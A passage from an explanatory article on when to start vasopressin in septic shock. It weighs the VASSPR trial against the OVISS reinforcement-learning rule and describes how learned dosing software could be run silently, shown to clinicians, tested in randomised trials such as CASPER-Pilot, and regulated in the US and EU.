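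The trial randomised hospitals instead of individual patients. Each hospital started with a randomly assigned threshold and switched thresholds every month. Patients kept the threshold in force when they entered the trial. A standing order specified when the nurse should start vasopressin, and a pop-up alert offered that order to clinicians who had not placed it. Clinicians could still start the drug earlier, later, or not at all.

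The trial enrolled 3,959 adults. Europa Press's *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports no significant difference over 28 days in survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes.

Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly to supply the body, was slightly more common with the early strategy. Vasopressin could cause this, because it narrows blood vessels, which makes pumping harder, but does not strengthen the heart's contractions as norepinephrine does. The difference could also be due to chance, because cardiogenic shock was one of ten safety outcomes and the protocol did not adjust for testing so many. Europa Press reports that the increase did not significantly affect the outcomes that matter most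 to patients.

Peltan and colleagues planned for 2,050 patients, enough to detect a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6% with 80% power. By the same calculation, a trial with 3,959 patients could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm of 2 points, which would still matter for a condition this common.

The thresholds also could not change treatment for every patient. Peltan and colleagues expected about 30% of patients never to reach a dose of 0.1, and a patient who passes 0.1 and 0.4 within minutes gets vasopressin at nearly the same time under either strategy. If the early strategy lowered the odds of death by 19% among patients who reached 0.1, as the OVISS odds ratio might suggest, their mortality would fall from the expected 40% to about 35%. Across all patients in the trial, mortality would fall by about 3.5 percentage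 points, and a trial of this size would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting that difference.

### How far the trial tests the learned rule

| Strategy | When vasopressin starts | Norepinephrine dose at start | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVISS rule | When starting has the higher Q-value | Median 0.20, middle half 0.08 to 0.45 | 87% |
| Clinicians in the OVISS data | When they judge it necessary | Median 0.37, middle half 0.17 to 0.69 | 31% |
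| VASSPR, early | At a fixed dose | 0.1 | About 70% expected to reach it |
| VASSPR, late | At a fixed dose | 0.4 | Those who reach it |

VASSPR's thresholds cover the doses where OVISS and clinicians differed most. Its late threshold is close to the clinicians' median, and its early one is below the rule's median. However, no more than half of the rule's starts came at norepinephrine doses between 0.1 and 0.4. About a quarter came below 0.08, before patients in either arm of the trial would normally start, and another quarter came above 0.45, after patients in both arms would normally have started.

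Besides the norepinephrine dose, time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score and lactate had a large influence on the rule's recommendations. For example, one patient might be on 0.06 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine with a rising lactate, while another is on 0.15 and recovering. The OVISS rule could recommend starting vasopressin only in the first patient, while VASSPR's early strategy would start it only in the second.

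A rule of this kind could be useful even though the trial found no average benefit. For example, if an early start lowered mortality by 4 percentage points in half of patients and raised it by 4 points in the other half, treating everyone early would not change average mortality, but treating only the patients who benefit would lower it by 2 points. OVISS would have to distinguish these groups well, but it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients. It could still help by choosing when to start, but few patients in the external data started at the hour it recommended.

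VASSPR therefore weakens the simplest explanation for the OVISS result, that vasopressin generally works better when started at a lower norepinephrine dose, but it doesn't show that OVISS is ineffective. Kalimouttou and colleagues had suggested several ways an earlier start could help, including better filtration in the kidneys and less exposure to norepinephrine. The kidney result is the harder one to reconcile with the trial. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had less than half the odds of kidney replacement therapy, but an early start in VASSPR brought no reported improvement in days free of that therapy, the trial's main secondary outcome. An association that large is more likely to come from confounding than from a benefit confined to OVISS's choice of timing.

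Peltan, the trial's lead investigator, told Europa Press that clinicians can safely wait to see whether shock worsens before adding a costly infusion. For the average patient, the trial's evidence for waiting is much stronger than OVISS's evidence for starting early. Researchers would have to randomise patients or hospitals to the learned rule itself to find out whether it adds any benefit.

### Running beside clinicians without advising them

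Before such a trial, a hospital can run a policy silently. The software receives live data and stores its recommendations, but clinicians do not see them. Patients' treatment stays the same, so the main risks are to their privacy and to the hospital's computer systems.

Silent running can expose problems that do not show up in stored records. OVISS, for example, used hourly averages of each measurement. At 10:10, the average for 10:00 to 11:00 does not exist yet, so live software has to use older data or average only the last few minutes. Laboratory results cause a similar problem. If blood is drawn at 10:00 and the database stamps the lactate result with that time, a policy tested retrospectively may use the result at 10:00, although the laboratory did not report it until 10:40.

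For a norepinephrine policy, the software should record the dose on the pump next to each recommendation. Researchers can then count how often following the advice would have changed the infusion by more than 0.2 µg/kg/min, including jumps hidden by dose binning. They can also ask clinicians about a sample of disagreements within a day or so, while the clinicians still remember reasons they did not chart.

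Silent running cannot show whether the policy's advice would help, because patients still receive the clinicians' doses. Comparing deaths when clinicians agreed with the policy against deaths when they disagreed would have the same problem as the OVISS analysis.

### Advice that clinicians can reject

In the next stage, clinicians see the recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Researchers can measure how often clinicians accept it, how long they take to decide and how blood pressure responds. Bad advice can now harm patients if a clinician accepts it, and even good advice can harm them by delaying or distracting the clinician.

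Physicians in the simulated ward study by Festor and colleagues would have let 17% of unsafe recommendations through. At that rate, if a policy gives unsafe advice once in 1,000 decisions and a unit makes 480 decisions a day, one unsafe recommendation would get past the clinicians about every 12 days.

What counts as accepting advice depends on the action space. With OVISS, the clinician either starts vasopressin or does not. With a bin from 0.22 to 0.45 µg/kg/min, a clinician can comply with either 0.23 or 0.44, so patients may receive very different doses even when acceptance is high. A continuous policy needs a tolerance, such as 0.02 on either side of the recommended dose. For a stepwise policy, researchers also have to record the dose when the advice is given, because "up by 0.05" means a different dose if the nurse has just changed the rate.

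Outcomes at this stage are hard to interpret. Clinicians will probably reject advice more often in unusual or very sick patients, so patients whose clinicians accept the advice may do better even if the policy has no effect. Comparing mortality before and after a hospital starts using the software is not much more reliable, because staffing, patients and other treatments also change.

### Randomising the policy

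A randomised trial can show whether using the policy changes outcomes. The policy's advice may harm patients in the group that uses it, and patients in the control group may miss a benefit. An independent committee should therefore review the results during the trial and be able to stop it. VASSPR's committee reviewed safety every six months and formally checked once for a large difference in effectiveness.

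VASSPR's monthly switching would also suit a trial of a learned policy. If clinicians treat one patient with the policy's advice and the next without it, they may apply what they learned from the first to the second, which makes the groups more alike. Assigning a whole hospital to one strategy for a month reduces this problem, but staff will still remember the previous month.

The ethics would be more difficult. VASSPR had permission to enrol patients without individual consent, partly because there is no time to ask during shock and partly because the ethics board considered the added risk minimal. Both thresholds were within usual practice, clinicians could ignore them, and the study used only data from routine care. A dosing policy that often recommends rare doses could not be defended as usual practice. Keeping a policy within the support of the data therefore makes a trial easier to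 justify and the Q-values easier to estimate, but it also reduces the difference that the trial can measure.

Researchers would need about 17,000 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 33% to 31% with 80% power, even without allowing for differences between hospitals. That is more than four times as many as VASSPR enrolled. A norepinephrine policy that usually stays within 0.02 µg/kg/min of what clinicians would have given may have a smaller effect and so need even more patients. An earlier trial could instead measure the hours with MAP below 60 mmHg, total norepinephrine exposure and confirmed ischaemia, which respond more directly to the dose.

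No completed trial of this kind appears to exist for OVISS or any other learned vasopressor policy. The Bottom Line supports testing a reinforcement learning system in practice, with a person checking its decisions, but recommends updating the OVISS model with newer offline methods first.

### CASPER-Pilot

A smaller trial, CASPER-Pilot (NCT06709573), is testing whether hospital software can randomise patients in one medical intensive care unit at the Cleveland Clinic. It plans to enrol 300 adults whose norepinephrine dose exceeds a set threshold, according to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*. Decision support in Epic, the hospital's electronic record system, assigns them to start vasopressin early or at the standard time. Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, updated on 12 March 2026, lists the trial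 as recruiting.

The trial mainly tests whether the software can produce two groups that start vasopressin at clearly different norepinephrine doses. According to Syfrah, another trial listing, the researchers will also measure how often clinicians follow the tool and how often the norepinephrine dose when vasopressin is started falls within the assigned range. With 150 patients in each group and a mortality of about 33%, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points, so it will provide little evidence about survival.

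A trial of a learned policy could use the same method as CASPER-Pilot, which does not test one itself. The record system could randomise patients between a fixed threshold and a rule like OVISS, show the clinician the assigned advice and record what happened. If clinicians in Cleveland often ignore a simple threshold, a trial of more complicated advice would need a better way to deliver it.

### Rules for software that recommends a dose

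In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A threshold like VASSPR's easily meets this condition, because a nurse only has to compare two numbers. A neural network that combines dozens of measurements is much harder to check while a patient's blood pressure is falling, so it would probably count as a device, and the manufacturer would need Food and Drug Administration authorisation to sell it.

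The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a decision based on it could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if the decision could seriously worsen a patient's health, and to class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A wrong vasopressor dose can do either, so class III seems likely for software that recommends doses. An independent body must assess devices in these three classes before they are sold. The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices, but they did not yet apply in late 2026.
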